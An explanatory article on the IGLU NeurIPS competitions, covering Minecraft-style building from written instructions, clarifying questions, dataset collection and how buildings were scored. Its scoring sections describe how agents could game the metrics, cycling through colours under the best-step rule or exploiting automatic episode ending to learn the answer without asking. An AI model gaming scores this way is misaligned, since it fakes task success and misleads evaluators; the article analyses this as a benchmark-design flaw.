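# The IGLU competitions: building from natural-language instructions and asking when they are unclear

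## The building task and the two competitions

IGLU (Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment) was a pair of competitions held in 2021 and 2022 at NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. Entrants wrote programs, called agents, that acted in a block world resembling the video game Minecraft. An agent read a person's written instructions for a structure of coloured blocks and tried to build it. In 2022 entrants could also submit, with or without a building agent, a program that judged whether an instruction was clear enough to carry out and, if not, picked a question to ask. "Grounded" means that the words are linked to a world in which the agent can act, so the agent has to connect "the red block" to a particular red block.

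Some instructions fit more than one structure. *Transforming Human-Centered AI Collaboration* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of one person who wrote "Place four blocks to the east of the highest block horizontally" and a second who replied "Which color blocks?" instead of building. Blocks came in six colours, so there are six possible structures if all four blocks must be the same colour, and 1,296 if the colours may mix. It is also unclear whether the row should run away from the highest block or across its eastern side.

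The intended structure is what the writer of that sentence wanted built. A literal reading is any structure that satisfies the words, whether or not the writer meant it, so four blue blocks in a row are one literal reading and four red ones are another. The organisers scored each building against what they called the target structure, an arrangement of blocks stored in the computer's memory. The target stands in for the intended structure because a program cannot check a building against anyone's intention.

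The target stored in the computer is usually a good stand-in for what the instructor means, but the two can differ. Narayan-Chen, Jayannavar and Hockenmaier (2019) point out in *Collaborative Dialogue in Minecraft*, the paper on which IGLU drew most heavily, that an instructor looking at a ready-made target may misread it and give wrong instructions. An agent can also be right by luck. If all six colours are equally likely, an agent that always guesses a single colour for the four blocks above will get the colour right one time in six, and a single building with the right colour doesn't show whether the agent guessed or understood.

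### The roles and the block world

The game has two roles. The Architect knows the target structure, or has made it, and gives instructions in words. The Builder places and removes blocks and cannot see the target. In the 2019 version, both are people, and they type to each other in a chat window. The Architect can move around the scene and watch the Builder work but cannot touch a block, and the Builder never sees the Architect. The Builder can learn about the target only through the chat, where the Architect can also point out a misplaced block. In IGLU's automatic scoring, the Builder was a program and its instructions were text that one person had written earlier for another, so there was no Architect watching to point out mistakes.

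Building takes place in a zone of 11 by 11 cells, nine cells high. Each of the 1,089 cells is empty or holds one blue, red, green, orange, purple or yellow block. If the supply of blocks is unlimited, the zone can be filled in 7^1,089 ways, a number with more than 900 digits. (In the 2019 game the Builder carried 20 blocks of each colour.) A new block must touch the ground or a face of another block. Blocks do not fall, however, so a Builder can make one float by setting it against a support and then removing the support. A Builder told to "build a floating yellow block" must therefore use a temporary support that the instruction does not mention. Narayan-Chen and colleagues found floating blocks in 53.6 per cent of their target structures.

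Kiseleva, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment*, their account of the first contest, describe what an agent received at each moment:

- a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels from the agent's own point of view
- six numbers for the blocks left in each colour
- a snapshot of the building zone, with a code in every cell (0 for air, 1 for a blue block and so on)
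- the agent's position and the two angles of its gaze
- the text of the dialogue

An agent can look up the location of every block in the snapshot, but if it has only the picture, it must work out locations from perspective and can't see what is behind it. In 2022 the organisers let teams use the snapshot and the position while training a model but barred them from using special properties of the environment during the evaluation. In the organisers' own sample agent, the part that placed blocks used the picture, the stock of blocks, a compass reading and the location of the next block, which another part had derived from the text.

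In 2021 teams could choose among three sets of controls. One imitated a human player's keyboard and mouse, another moved the agent in steps from one block's centre to the next, and the third let it fly freely through the zone. The 2022 environment offered continuous camera movement and 14 separate actions: doing nothing, stepping in four directions, jumping, placing a block, breaking a block and choosing one of the six colours. The agent in *Learning to Solve Voxel Building Embodied Tasks from Pixels and Natural Language* (2022) walked rather than flew. Gravity acted on the agent but not on the blocks, so it had to climb to build high. In that work an episode, meaning one run on one task from the starting blocks to the end of building, ended when the structure was complete or after 500 time steps. For the 2022 contest the organisers added an action that let the agent declare it had finished.

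### From a map to a building site

Typed commands about blocks in artificial intelligence go back to Terry Winograd's work of the early 1970s, but IGLU's division of roles goes back to the HCRC Map Task, a collection of recorded conversations from the early 1990s. In each conversation, an Instruction Giver describes a route to a Follower, and their maps differ in significant details. Narayan-Chen and colleagues kept the unequal roles and knowledge but moved the game into three dimensions and had the pair build something new instead of finding a route among existing objects. Their Minecraft Dialogue Corpus contains 509 conversations with complete game logs.

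In earlier block corpora by Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, each pair of before-and-after scenes came with a single written instruction to an imaginary partner. In the 2019 corpus, the partner was real and could reply. Replies matter because, as Narayan-Chen and colleagues observed, Architects often gave instructions that they thought were sufficient but that left the Builder clearly confused.

The 2019 paper also predicted that an artificial Builder would need only simple replies but would have difficulty carrying out complex instructions in context, knowing when to ask questions, and understanding the answers. IGLU made tasks of the first two. Neither competition included a task in which the Builder had to understand an answer to its own question, although the recorded dialogues include human Builders' questions and the answers they received.

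Kiseleva, Li and colleagues chose Minecraft because they adopted an earlier argument that a helper in a game is far cheaper to develop and maintain than one in the physical world, while the game's coarse grid and simple physics still allow many kinds of instruction. They also hoped that the game's popularity would attract willing human partners. Their underlying aim was to bring together researchers who work on language and those who work on reinforcement learning, the method of training an agent by trial, error and numerical reward.

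### How the organisers divided the problem

The organisers defined an interactive agent as one that follows instructions correctly, asks for clarification when needed, and "quickly adapt[s] newly acquired skills". The definition stayed nearly the same from the first contest to the second, and Mohanty and colleagues repeated it in 2023. Both contests had a task for following instructions, and the 2022 contest also had one for asking for clarification, but no task measured adaptation by itself.

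In 2021 the organisers thought the whole problem might be too complex for a reasonable end-to-end solution, so they split it into components that teams could study separately and later combine into one system. They began with two questions, how to teach and how to learn. The first became the Architect task, in which a program received the full details of the target, the half-built structure and the conversation so far, and had to produce the Architect's next utterance. The organisers compared its wording with what the human Architect had typed at that point. No team beat the organisers' sample program, and the task did not return in 2022.

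The question of how to learn led to two kinds of Builder. A silent Builder must act on the instructions as given, while an interactive Builder may ask the Architect questions when it is unsure. Only the silent Builder became a task; the organisers left the interactive one to future competitions "due to difficulty". To train silent Builders, they wrote a simple substitute for the Architect that could give instructions but not explain them. It held the steps of a recorded dialogue in a queue and issued them one at a time (for example, "in about the middle, build a column five tall"), moving on when a trained model classified the current step as complete.

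*IGLU 2022* (Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues, 2022), the proposal for the second contest, announced interactive agents as the main focus. It put the asking of questions in a separate language task rather than introducing the interactive Builder as first conceived. The task had two parts. In the first, "when to ask", a program read an instruction and decided whether it was sufficient or needed clarification. In the second, "what to ask", it had to find the right question for an unclear instruction. AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest, illustrated this with the instruction "Help me build a house" and the questions "What material should I use to build the house?" and "Where do you want it?" Real IGLU instructions were narrower, since the blocks had no material and differed only in colour.

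In the 2022 building task, the Builder still did not speak. Each task came with a dialogue in two parts. The context utterances described blocks that were already there, which the environment placed correctly before the agent began. The target utterances described the blocks the agent had to add or remove. An agent therefore started from a correct scene even if it would have misunderstood the earlier instructions.

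The organisers expected that others could combine good solutions to the two tasks into a pipeline. One program would check the instruction and, if necessary, obtain an answer; a second would build from the instruction and the answer. The contest never ran such a pipeline. The language task was independent of learning to act in the 3D world, according to AIcrowd's page, and teams could enter either task without the other. This made each task manageable, but it also meant that a good question could not improve a building score, and that a Builder facing the four blocks of unstated colour had to guess the colour. Neither leaderboard could therefore show whether asking helps an agent build the intended structure.

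### A faster world

The first contest ran on Malmo, Microsoft's software for connecting artificial agents to Minecraft. Reinforcement learning needs millions of practice steps, and Malmo produced them slowly. Each of the 2021 sample Builders trained on only one target structure, but a useful Builder must also build structures it was not trained on. According to the 2022 proposal, building unfamiliar structures requires large-scale training and many experiments, which the old environment did not permit.

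The organisers replaced it with GridWorld, a pure Python program based on a simplified open-source imitation of Minecraft. They left out the game's many unused features and separated the drawing of pictures from the rest so that teams could switch it off. Kiseleva and colleagues report that GridWorld runs at 17,000 steps per second without pictures and 4,000 with them, or 85 and 20 times faster than the 2021 environment. Both ratios imply that the old environment ran at about 200 steps per second. The organisers trained their new sample Builder for a billion steps, without pictures, in 15 hours on a machine with a single graphics processor. This would have taken about 58 days at the old speed. IGLU's code page for the old environment now carries a notice that the organisers no longer support it and that entrants should use GridWorld.

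With GridWorld, an agent could practice placing blocks almost without limit, but a person still had to supply every new instruction with a known target.

### Dates, organisers and entrants

Julia Kiseleva of Microsoft Research is the first author of the organisers' reports on both contests. Her co-organisers in 2021 came from the University of Amsterdam, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, the research institute AIRI, Amazon's Alexa AI and Facebook AI, among others. The University of Waterloo joined in 2022. Julia Hockenmaier, who co-wrote the 2019 corpus paper, sat on the advisory board in both years.

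The organisers scheduled the first contest to open on 26 July 2021. Its silent Builder track drew 37 registered participants and 96 submissions. The second contest began with a warm-up phase on 25 July 2022 and officially opened on 13 August. Submissions closed on 21 October for the building task and 31 October for the language task, and an online presentation at NeurIPS followed on 2 and 3 December. The organisers reserved $3,500 of the $16,500 prize fund for entries of particular research interest, whatever their rank.

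In *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment*, the retrospective on the second contest, Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues (2023) count 54 teams with 398 participants. They report 382 submissions to the building task, from 15 active teams, and 696 to the language task. AIcrowd's page also shows 696 for language, but 384 for building. The organisers disqualified two building submissions, which may explain the difference, though this explanation appears in neither source. The 2021 figures cover a single track, so the two years are not strictly comparable, but the growth is large by any measure. Kiseleva and colleagues attribute it mainly to easier entry. GridWorld allowed large-scale training, and the new sample Builder came in separate parts, so a team with little experience of reinforcement learning could improve the language part without changing the rest.

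The organisers' papers and contest pages mention no third edition. After the contests, *IDAT* (2024) presented IGLU's dialogues and single instructions, along with the tool for collecting more, as a resource for research on interactive agents.

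## Records of human builders and what they say about intention

To score a building, the organisers needed an instruction and a record of the structure it described. They got both from people, in three collections. In the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus and in the Seed dataset, IGLU's own first collection, researchers gave the Architect a target structure to describe. In the later and larger IGLU dataset, a person built freely for a minute and then described the resulting structure, which became the target.

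| | Minecraft Dialogue Corpus | Seed dataset | IGLU dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the target | Researchers gave it to the Architect | Researchers gave it to the Architect | The writer had just built it |
| Exchange | Live chat between two people | Turns taken at different times | One instruction, then one reader |
| Size | 509 games | 127 games (47 in earlier papers) | 8,136 instructions |
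| Targets | 163 | 31 | One per instruction |
| Clarifying questions | Part of the chat | 126 | 1,056 |

### Games with an assigned target

Forty volunteers played the games in the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus over three weeks. Kiseleva and colleagues, in their report on the first contest, say that games lasted 8.55 minutes on average. The corpus has 509 games for 163 building tasks, or about three conversations for each target. The researchers set the Architect's goal before the Architect typed anything, so writing "left" instead of "right" did not change the target. The Architect could see the misplaced block and correct the mistake in the next message.

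These games needed two people at the same time and special software, which confined them to the laboratory. For the Seed dataset, the organisers moved the game to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. According to *IDAT*, 230 people contributed to IGLU's collections and earned $15 an hour. The Seed targets came from the 2019 corpus. An Architect looked at the target and the structure so far, chose a viewpoint (north, south, east, west or above) and wrote the next step. The tool then turned the Builder to face the same way, and the Builder either built or asked a question.

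The players did not have to be online together, so several people could work on the same game. *IDAT* shows one structure that five people worked on. Nobody could be both Architect and Builder for the same structure, but the person who answered a Builder's question was not necessarily the one who wrote the unclear instruction. The target stays the same throughout a game, so a new Architect can describe it, but can only guess what the previous Architect meant. The instructions and answers in a game therefore may not all reflect one person's intention.

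A single turn is harder to interpret than a whole game. According to IGLU's repository page, the record of a game includes the location of every block in the zone at each moment. The assigned target shows the finished structure, but not how it should look after, say, the fourth of ten steps. The only structure on record for that step is the one the Builder made. An agent scored against it would be compared with the Builder's interpretation of the instruction, not with what the Architect intended. The Architect's next message gives some indication of whether the Builder understood.

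A Seed game counted as complete when the Architect marked it complete. The organisers then removed missing and low-quality submissions, including instructions of fewer than five words. They published figures for completed games only, so the figures cannot be used to work out how often people failed to build the target.

The organisers also labelled the 31 targets by hand. They found 27 that a Builder could not finish without placing blocks and removing them again, and 25 that were too tall to build from the ground. The labels are not fully reliable, because the organisers also described seven targets as having all their blocks on the ground. That makes 32, so at least one of the 31 targets must have been labelled both flat and too tall.

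### The size of the Seed dataset

Kiseleva and colleagues counted 47 completed Seed games, with a median length of 59 minutes and a total of 871 utterances. Mohanty and colleagues repeated these figures in 2023. A year later, *IDAT* reported 127 games, a median of 16 minutes and 811 instructions. None of these papers explains the change.

Judging from the other figures, the organisers probably divided much the same exchanges into more, shorter games, perhaps by changing their rule for where a game begins and ends, rather than simply collecting 80 more games. All three papers report 126 clarifying questions and an average length of 19.32 words. New games would almost certainly have added questions and changed the average, and they could not have reduced the amount of text.

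The 2024 figures are only partly consistent. With 127 games, 811 instructions come to 6.4 per game. If a Builder's turn follows each instruction, a game should have about 13 turns, which is close to the average of 14 that *IDAT* reports. But *IDAT* also reports an average of two questions per game, and 126 questions in 127 games is about one per game (in 47 games, it would be 2.7). The figures 871 and 811 differ by one digit, so one may be a misprint. The count of 126 questions is the most dependable figure because it never changes, and any average per game is doubtful.

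### A minute of building, then a description

Mohanty and colleagues say that the Mechanical Turk workers had trouble with the building games and with writing instructions for a specific target. The organisers also wanted more data, faster, so they simplified the task for the second contest. *Collecting Interactive Multi-modal Datasets for Grounded Language Understanding* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes the new two-stage procedure.

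In the first stage, a worker received a half-finished structure from a Seed game, spent one minute changing it and then described the changes as an instruction to someone else. The organisers removed instructions that were very short or not in English, along with the work of people who kept submitting the same instruction. In the second stage, another worker judged whether each remaining instruction was clear, then carried it out if it was or wrote a clarifying question if it wasn't.

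This produced 8,136 instructions averaging 18.29 words. The readers marked 7,080 as clear and 1,056, or 12.98 per cent, as unclear. The organisers set aside 1,293 instructions for testing and released 6,843 for training, with nearly the same share of unclear ones in each part (12.7 and 13.0 per cent).

Under the new procedure, a writer in the IGLU dataset chose a structure and then built it, whereas an Architect with an assigned target has to adopt somebody else's structure as a goal. In this respect, the writer's target is closer to a real person's intention than an assigned target is. In their proposal for the second contest, Kiseleva and colleagues planned for the player to finish "the structure the player had in mind" before writing, and they called the resulting texts "retrospective descriptions".

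The writer builds the target first and describes it afterwards, so the instruction can misdescribe the target. Suppose a writer puts three red blocks on the west side of a tower and then writes "east" by mistake. A Builder who follows the instruction exactly will put all three blocks in the wrong place, while one who confuses east and west will copy the target perfectly. In a live game, the Architect would see the blocks go up on the wrong side and say so, but here the writer has already left. The second reader can't catch the mistake either, because "put three red blocks on the east side" is clear. The instruction would go into the dataset as one of the 7,080 clear ones, with a target that contradicts it.

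The mistake can also happen during building. A writer who misplaces a block or runs out of time may describe the structure they wanted instead of the one they built. The stored target then differs from both the description and the intention.

A writer may also leave out a detail because they do not care about it. Someone who places four green blocks and writes "four blocks" may have forgotten to mention the colour or may think any colour will do. The record does not show which, because the target has four green blocks in both cases. If any colour would do, the target is more specific than what the writer wanted. The organisers reduced this problem by asking for instructions that would let another person rebuild the same structure, so a missing colour is more likely to be an oversight.

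The organisers published no estimate of how often any of this happened. The writers probably made few mistakes, because they were describing a minute's work that they had just finished. But a difference between an agent's building and the target does not by itself show that the agent misunderstood the writer.

### What the readers asked

Mohanty and colleagues sort most of the clarifying questions into four kinds, without saying how many there were of each:

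- **Colour.** The request for four blocks to the east of the highest block is an example.
- **Direction or position.** One writer wanted a Builder to "break three blue blocks and place two green ones". The reader asked where the green ones should go.
- **Number.** "Built yellow blocks across the north" led the reader to ask how many.
- **Which existing blocks.** A writer wanted three stacked red blocks on the east side replaced with blue ones. The reader saw four red blocks in the stack and asked which three to destroy.

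A reader can spot a missing colour or number from the sentence alone, but has to look at the structure to see the problem with the red blocks, since the same sentence would be clear if the stack had three. The reader's question also assumes that the writer meant three. If the writer had removed all four and miscounted, the correct answer would be "all of them", and a Builder who removed three would get the structure wrong.

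The starting structure can also make an instruction clearer than its text alone suggests. In *Dataset problem*, a post on the contest's forum, xu_cheng printed several rows of the released file, including the one about the four blocks, with the name of its starting world. Another forum post, *Some question about data*, shows that this world contained a single stack of five blocks, all of the same type, so only one block could be the "highest block". A Builder might also have reasoned that the new blocks should match the only colour present, built the row in that colour and marked the instruction as clear, but this reader asked a question instead.

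Many of the instructions have more gaps than the recorded question covers. One instruction was "Destroy 2 purple blocks and then build 3 green blocks diagonally", and the reader asked which purple blocks to destroy. Even with an answer, the reader would not know where the green diagonal starts or which way it runs. Another writer wanted two orange blocks "above and below" a third, which could mean two blocks in total or two on each side, but the reader asked about a purple block mentioned earlier in the instruction. "Facing north and purple green blocks will arrange one by one" lacks a position, a number and possibly a verb, and the reader asked only about the position.

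The dataset has exactly one question for each unclear instruction, so it records one gap that one reader noticed rather than everything the Builder would need to know. An agent could sensibly ask where to start the green diagonal, but its question would not match the recorded one, which matters for how the 2022 contest scored questions.

### How far readers agree about clarity

The organisers tested the labels by comparing three annotators' judgements of 100 randomly chosen instructions. *IDAT* reports that the agreement was only "fair" on Krippendorff's measure and concludes that judgements of ambiguity can be highly subjective. Annotators may disagree about whether an instruction is ambiguous, and those who agree that it is may ask about different things.

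Krippendorff's measure, usually called alpha, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 if the annotators always agree and about 0 if they agree no more often than chance. Correcting for chance matters here because most instructions are clear. Two people who each marked a random 13 per cent of the instructions as unclear would agree about 77 per cent of the time.

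*IDAT* describes the agreement between annotators as "fair" but does not give the value of alpha. On a scale that researchers often use for measures of this type, "fair" means 0.21 to 0.40. When one annotator marks an instruction as unclear, the probability that another does the same is p + alpha × (1 − p), where p is the share of unclear instructions. If the organisers used that scale, and if 13 per cent of the 100 instructions were unclear, this probability is between 31 and 48 per cent. Two annotators would then give the same label to between 82 and 86 per cent of all the instructions, but mostly because they agreed on the clear ones.

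Whether an instruction is clear therefore depends on the text, on the structure already in the zone and on how much the reader is willing to assume. When only one person reads each instruction, it is labelled "unclear" if that person chose to ask a question and "clear" if they were willing to start building. A program trained to predict these labels is partly learning when particular readers chose to ask, and it cannot predict the labels perfectly if the readers would have disagreed with one another.

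The rules of the task may also have affected where readers drew the line between clear and unclear instructions. A reader who marked an instruction as unclear had to write a question or lose the submission. Mohanty and colleagues say they also blocked workers who kept asking similar questions. This was a reasonable way to catch careless work, but many instructions leave out the same kind of detail, and a worker who asked about colour whenever it was missing could have looked careless too. A worker could avoid that risk by guessing a colour and building. The organisers do not report whether this happened.

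### A missing human ceiling

The second person's structure could help with most of these problems. For each of the 7,080 clear instructions, one person built a structure and described it, and another started from the same blocks and tried to rebuild it from the description. Comparing the two structures would show how much of the original a human reader can recover from the description, and would give a human score against which to judge an agent.

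The organisers' tool could store the second building. *IDAT* gives a format for a Builder's record that includes the final state of the world, a log of every movement and block change, and a field for a clarifying question. But the files for the 2022 language task do not appear to include these buildings. AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022 IGLU Challenge NLP Task* page lists a table of instructions and questions, a bank of questions and a folder of starting worlds. The rows that xu_cheng printed contain the starting world, the instruction, the label and any question, but no reference to a finished building.

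The actions in the main dataset must be those of the person who wrote the instructions, although the papers are not entirely clear about this. Mohanty and colleagues write of "corresponding actions performed based on those instructions", which sounds like the second person's actions, but the 8,136 pairs of instructions and actions include the 1,056 instructions that the second person questioned instead of carrying out. The organisers had also collected and filtered the pairs before the second stage began.

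None of the organisers' papers on the dataset reports a comparison between the two buildings. Without one, a low score for an agent is hard to interpret. If human readers reproduced the writer's structure 95 per cent of the time, almost all of an agent's errors would be its own. If they managed only 60 per cent, many of the errors would come from instructions that did not contain enough information, or that contained the wrong information. (Both percentages are invented for illustration.)

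Having a third person build from the same instruction would show more. If the two readers independently build the same structure and it differs from the writer's, the writer probably misdescribed their own. If the two readers build different structures, the instruction probably left something open, even though somebody marked it as clear. This would test clarity better than asking people whether an instruction is clear, because it would also catch readers who guess without realising it.

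The extra work would be modest. At one minute per building, a new reader could work through the 1,129 clear instructions in the test set in about 19 hours, for around $280 at the rate the organisers paid. All 7,080 would take 118 hours and cost about $1,770. These estimates exclude the platform's fees and the time needed to read the instructions.

Such a score would not be a strict upper limit, because careless workers on Mechanical Turk could make it too low. An agent trained on thousands of examples could also learn the writers' habits, such as which colour they tend to use when they don't mention one, and so outscore a person who hasn't seen those examples.

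The Seed games show that people can build an assigned target when an Architect sees their progress and can correct them. The IGLU dataset poses a harder problem, because the reader has one description and no corrections. The organisers published no figure for how well people do at this harder problem, and the Seed games do not provide one.

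## How a building was compared with the target

There is no human result to compare an agent's score with, so readers can interpret the score only by knowing how the organisers compared the agent's building with the stored target. In 2021 they used a reward, a success rate and a completion rate. In 2022 they used a different reward and ranked the teams by F1 score. All of these measures compare two grids of numbers, one for the building and one for the target, and none of them uses the instruction. IGLU's documentation for the 2021 environment describes the target as a grid of the same form as the snapshot of the building zone.

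### Five buildings for one instruction

The instruction "Place four blocks to the east of the highest block horizontally" shows how the measures differ. Its starting world held a single stack of five blocks. Suppose that the stack is yellow and stands in the middle of the zone, and that the writer added four blue blocks in a row running east from the top block. (The colours are invented for the example.) The target then has nine blocks, of which the agent must add four. Different agents might leave:

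- a blue row on the east side, exactly like the target
- a red row in the same four cells
- a blue row on the west side, at the right height
- a blue row on the east side with only three blocks
- blue rows on both sides, so that four blocks are right and four are surplus

The red row fits the words of the instruction as well as the blue one does. The western row contradicts them.

### Maximal intersection

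The rewards in both contests depended on the maximal intersection, which is the largest number of target blocks that a building matches under any permitted shift or rotation. To keep the task simple, *NeurIPS 2021 Competition IGLU* (Kiseleva, Li and colleagues, 2021), the plan for the first contest, allowed an agent to build the structure anywhere in the zone. An agent that built the right shape a few cells too far north would still get full credit.

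Kiseleva and colleagues printed the algorithm in their plan for the second contest. It works as follows:

1. Set the best count to zero.
2. Shift the whole building some number of cells east or west and some number north or south. Any blocks that leave the zone are lost.
3. Count the cells in which the shifted building and the target have a block of the same colour. Ignore cells that are empty in the target.
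4. If this count is higher than the best count so far, keep it as the new best.
5. After trying every shift, turn the building by 90 degrees and go through the shifts again, until all four orientations are done.
6. Return the best count.

The shifts run from −11 to 11 in both horizontal directions and there are four rotations, so there are 23 × 23 × 4 = 2,116 alignments, each requiring a comparison of 1,089 cells. To save time, the organisers recalculated the result only when the agent had added or removed a block. They also skipped shifts that would push part of the target out of the zone. The target in the example covers a strip five cells long and one cell wide, which fits into the 11 by 11 floor plan in 77 positions for each rotation, leaving 308 alignments to check. If a target has a block in each corner of the zone, only the four rotations need to be checked.

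The algorithm never moves a building up or down, so a builder who overlooks the word "highest" and attaches the blue row to the fourth block of the stack instead of the fifth matches none of the four blue target blocks. Overlooking "east" does not affect the result. If the row is on the west side, the program turns the building by 180 degrees, after which the row points east, the yellow stack still lines up with the target's, and all nine blocks match.

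The compass direction has no effect on the match here because a single stack looks the same from every side. If there were also a green block on the ground north of the stack, turning the building would put that block in the wrong place, and the western row would match nine of ten target blocks. With a large, irregular starting structure, a wrong direction would reduce the match much more. In an empty zone it doesn't reduce the match at all, so a row along the north edge fully matches a target along the south edge.

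### What the agent earned for each action

In the 2022 plan, the reward at each step is the change in the maximal intersection, M, since the previous step:

reward at step t = M at step t − M at step t − 1

The total over an episode is the final M minus the starting M, because the intermediate values cancel. With only the yellow stack in place, M starts at 5. The exact row and the western row both end at 9, so their totals are 4. The total is 3 for the row of three and 0 for the red row. The double row also has a total of 4, because its four surplus blocks lie in cells that are empty in the target, and the algorithm does not check those cells.

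For the same reason, an agent earns nothing under this formula for removing unwanted blocks. An agent that had to break three blue blocks and place two green ones would earn the full reward for placing the green blocks correctly, even if it left the blue ones standing.

The 2021 reward took account of both kinds of mistake. Kiseleva and colleagues set it out in their report on the first contest:

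| Effect of the action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Raises the maximal intersection | +2 |
| Lowers the maximal intersection | −2 |
| Places a block without changing it | −1 |
| Removes a block without changing it | +1 |

Placing or removing one block changes M by at most one, and placing a block never lowers it. The total for an episode therefore has a simple form:

episode reward = 3 × (change in M) − (change in the number of blocks)

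The exact row and the western row each earn 3 × 4 − 4 = 8. The row of three earns 6. The double row earns 4, since each surplus block subtracts a point. The red row earns −4, which is worse than doing nothing. An agent cannot gain by repeatedly placing and breaking the same block, because the two rewards add up to zero.

The organisers' sample Builder for 2022 learned to place blocks from another reward, based on the distance between a block and its assigned cell, counted in cells along the three axes. A block in the right cell earned 1, a block one cell away 0.25 and a block two cells away 0.05, while blocks four or more cells away incurred small penalties. The agent also earned a bonus of 0.5 for correctly placing a block under its own feet, which helped it build high structures. This reward taught the agent to carry out placements, but not to work them out from the text.

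### Success and completion in 2021

The 2021 papers define three scores, each an average over N evaluation episodes:

reward score = sum of the episode rewards ÷ N

success rate = number of episodes in which the agent solved the task completely ÷ N

completion rate = sum of (1 − normalised Hamming distance) ÷ N

The success rate gives no credit for a partial match, so an unfinished row of three blocks counts the same as an untouched zone. Neither paper says whether a shifted or rotated copy of the target counted as a success, though being allowed to build anywhere suggests that it did.

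The Hamming distance is the number of cells in which two grids differ. The plan for the first contest calls it a straightforward measure of how well the Architect and Builder have worked together. Without shifts, the distance is 0 for the exact row and 1 for the row of three. It is 8 for the western row, because four blocks are missing in the east and there are four extra in the west. Three different errors all give a distance of 4: the wrong colour in the red row, too many blocks in the double row, and no new blocks in an untouched stack.

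To normalise the distance, the organisers had to divide it by some number, but neither paper gives the divisor. Dividing by the total number of cells, 1,089, would give nearly every building an almost perfect score. For a five-block target, an agent that left an empty zone unchanged would score 1 − 5/1,089, or 0.995.

The published results make this divisor very unlikely. The best team's completion rate in 2021 was 0.365, which with this divisor would mean about 690 wrong cells in an average building. If the agents carried 120 blocks, like the human Builders, and no target had more than 120 blocks, then a building and its target could differ in at most 240 cells, and the completion rate could not have fallen below 0.78.

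The organisers may have divided by the number of blocks in the target or by the number of cells that contain a block in either grid. The western row would score 0.11 with the first divisor (nine blocks) and 0.38 with the second (13 cells). A completion rate from 2021 therefore cannot be converted into a number of correct blocks.

### The best moment and the last step

The formulas for 2021 also leave out a step that Kiseleva and colleagues mention in their plan for the following year. The organisers had not scored the building as it stood at the end. They had calculated the score at every time step and kept the highest value:

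2021: score = highest value at any step of the episode

2022: score = value at the last step

The organisers wrote that the 2021 rule had favoured certain kinds of behaviour, such as choosing actions uniformly at random. They did not explain why, but if the rule counts only the best structure an agent produces, each new structure can raise the score and none can lower it. An agent that keeps placing and breaking blocks produces many structures, while one that uses the instruction to build once and then stops produces only a few. The winner of the 2021 Builder track was a random agent with a better choice of colours.

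The rule also let an agent score well without settling on an interpretation. An agent that did not know the colour of the row could build it in blue, break it, build it in red, and so on through all six colours. This takes at most 24 placements and 20 removals, plus walking. One of the six rows would be blue, and the agent would receive full marks for it even if it later built an orange one.

When the last step is scored, an agent gets no credit for an earlier, better version of the building that it has since spoiled. For example, if an agent builds the blue row correctly and then adds 12 stray blocks, its F1 score is 1 at its best step but only 0.4 at its last. The organisers added the action for declaring a building finished because an agent can't control when an episode ends if it runs to the time limit.

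As the organisers described the rules, the repair was incomplete, because an episode still ended automatically when the structure was finished. The agent going through the six colours would therefore be stopped when it finished the blue row, and its last step would be worth 1. If it finished a red row and the episode continued, it would also learn that red was wrong, without asking the question that a silent Builder is not allowed to ask. The organisers mention no such strategy in their descriptions of the winning entries, but an agent trained by trial and error to maximise its score could discover it.

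### The F1 score in 2022

F1 combines precision, the share of the agent's changes that were right, with recall, the share of the required changes that the agent made:

precision = correct changes ÷ changes the agent made

recall = correct changes ÷ changes required

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This simplifies to twice the number of correct changes, divided by the sum of the changes made and the changes required. For the row of three, it is 2 × 3 ÷ (3 + 4), or 0.857. For the double row, it is 2 × 4 ÷ (8 + 4), or 0.667. A red block where a blue one belongs is not a correct change, so the red row scores 0.

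Kiseleva and colleagues state in their retrospective on the 2022 contest that they compared the blocks added or removed, not the whole scene. The agent that placed two green blocks but did not remove three blue ones received full reward. Under this comparison, its F1 score would have been 0.571, because it made two correct changes out of the five required.

The earlier plan described comparing the complete target with everything in the zone at the end. Taken literally, this would have given agents credit for the yellow stack, which the environment had put there. In the example, an idle agent would have scored 0.714, and an agent that built the red row would have scored 0.556. Counting only changes gives both a score of 0.

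The table below gives the results for the five buildings and for an agent that adds nothing. Rewards are totals for the episode, and the values in the last two columns were calculated without allowing shifts.

| Building | Maximal intersection (out of 9) | 2021 reward | 2022 reward | Cells that differ | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue row, east | 9 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Red row, east | 5 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
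| Blue row, west | 9 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Three blue blocks, east | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.857 |
| Blue rows, both sides | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.667 |
| Nothing added | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The organisers ran several episodes for each task and then took a weighted average over the tasks. The weight w of a task was the number of blocks to add or remove:

final score = sum of (w × F1) ÷ sum of w

A structure that needs 20 changes therefore counts five times as much as the row of four. If an agent scored 1 on the row and 0.2 on the larger structure, its final score would be (4 × 1 + 20 × 0.2) ÷ 24, or 0.333. The plan had called for a plain average, which would be 0.6. The weighted score measures how many blocks an agent gets right more than how many instructions it understands, and misreading a colour lowers it more in a long instruction for a big structure than in a short one.

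According to AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022 IGLU Challenge*, the contest's main page, the organisers would use this automatic leaderboard score to choose the prize winners, although they also planned trials with people.

### Whether the final score allowed shifts

The organisers' papers do not make clear whether the 2022 F1 score allowed shifts and rotations. The retrospective describes two grids of changes and mentions no alignment between them, which suggests they were compared position by position. But the plan says the organisers would calculate the F1 score from "the intersection" between the final building and the target, and the only intersection it defines is the maximal one, taken over every shift and rotation.

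Comparison by position is the more natural reading, since the retrospective is later and describes the evaluation in more detail. But the choice makes a large difference for the western row, which scores 0 by position and 1 with free shifts.

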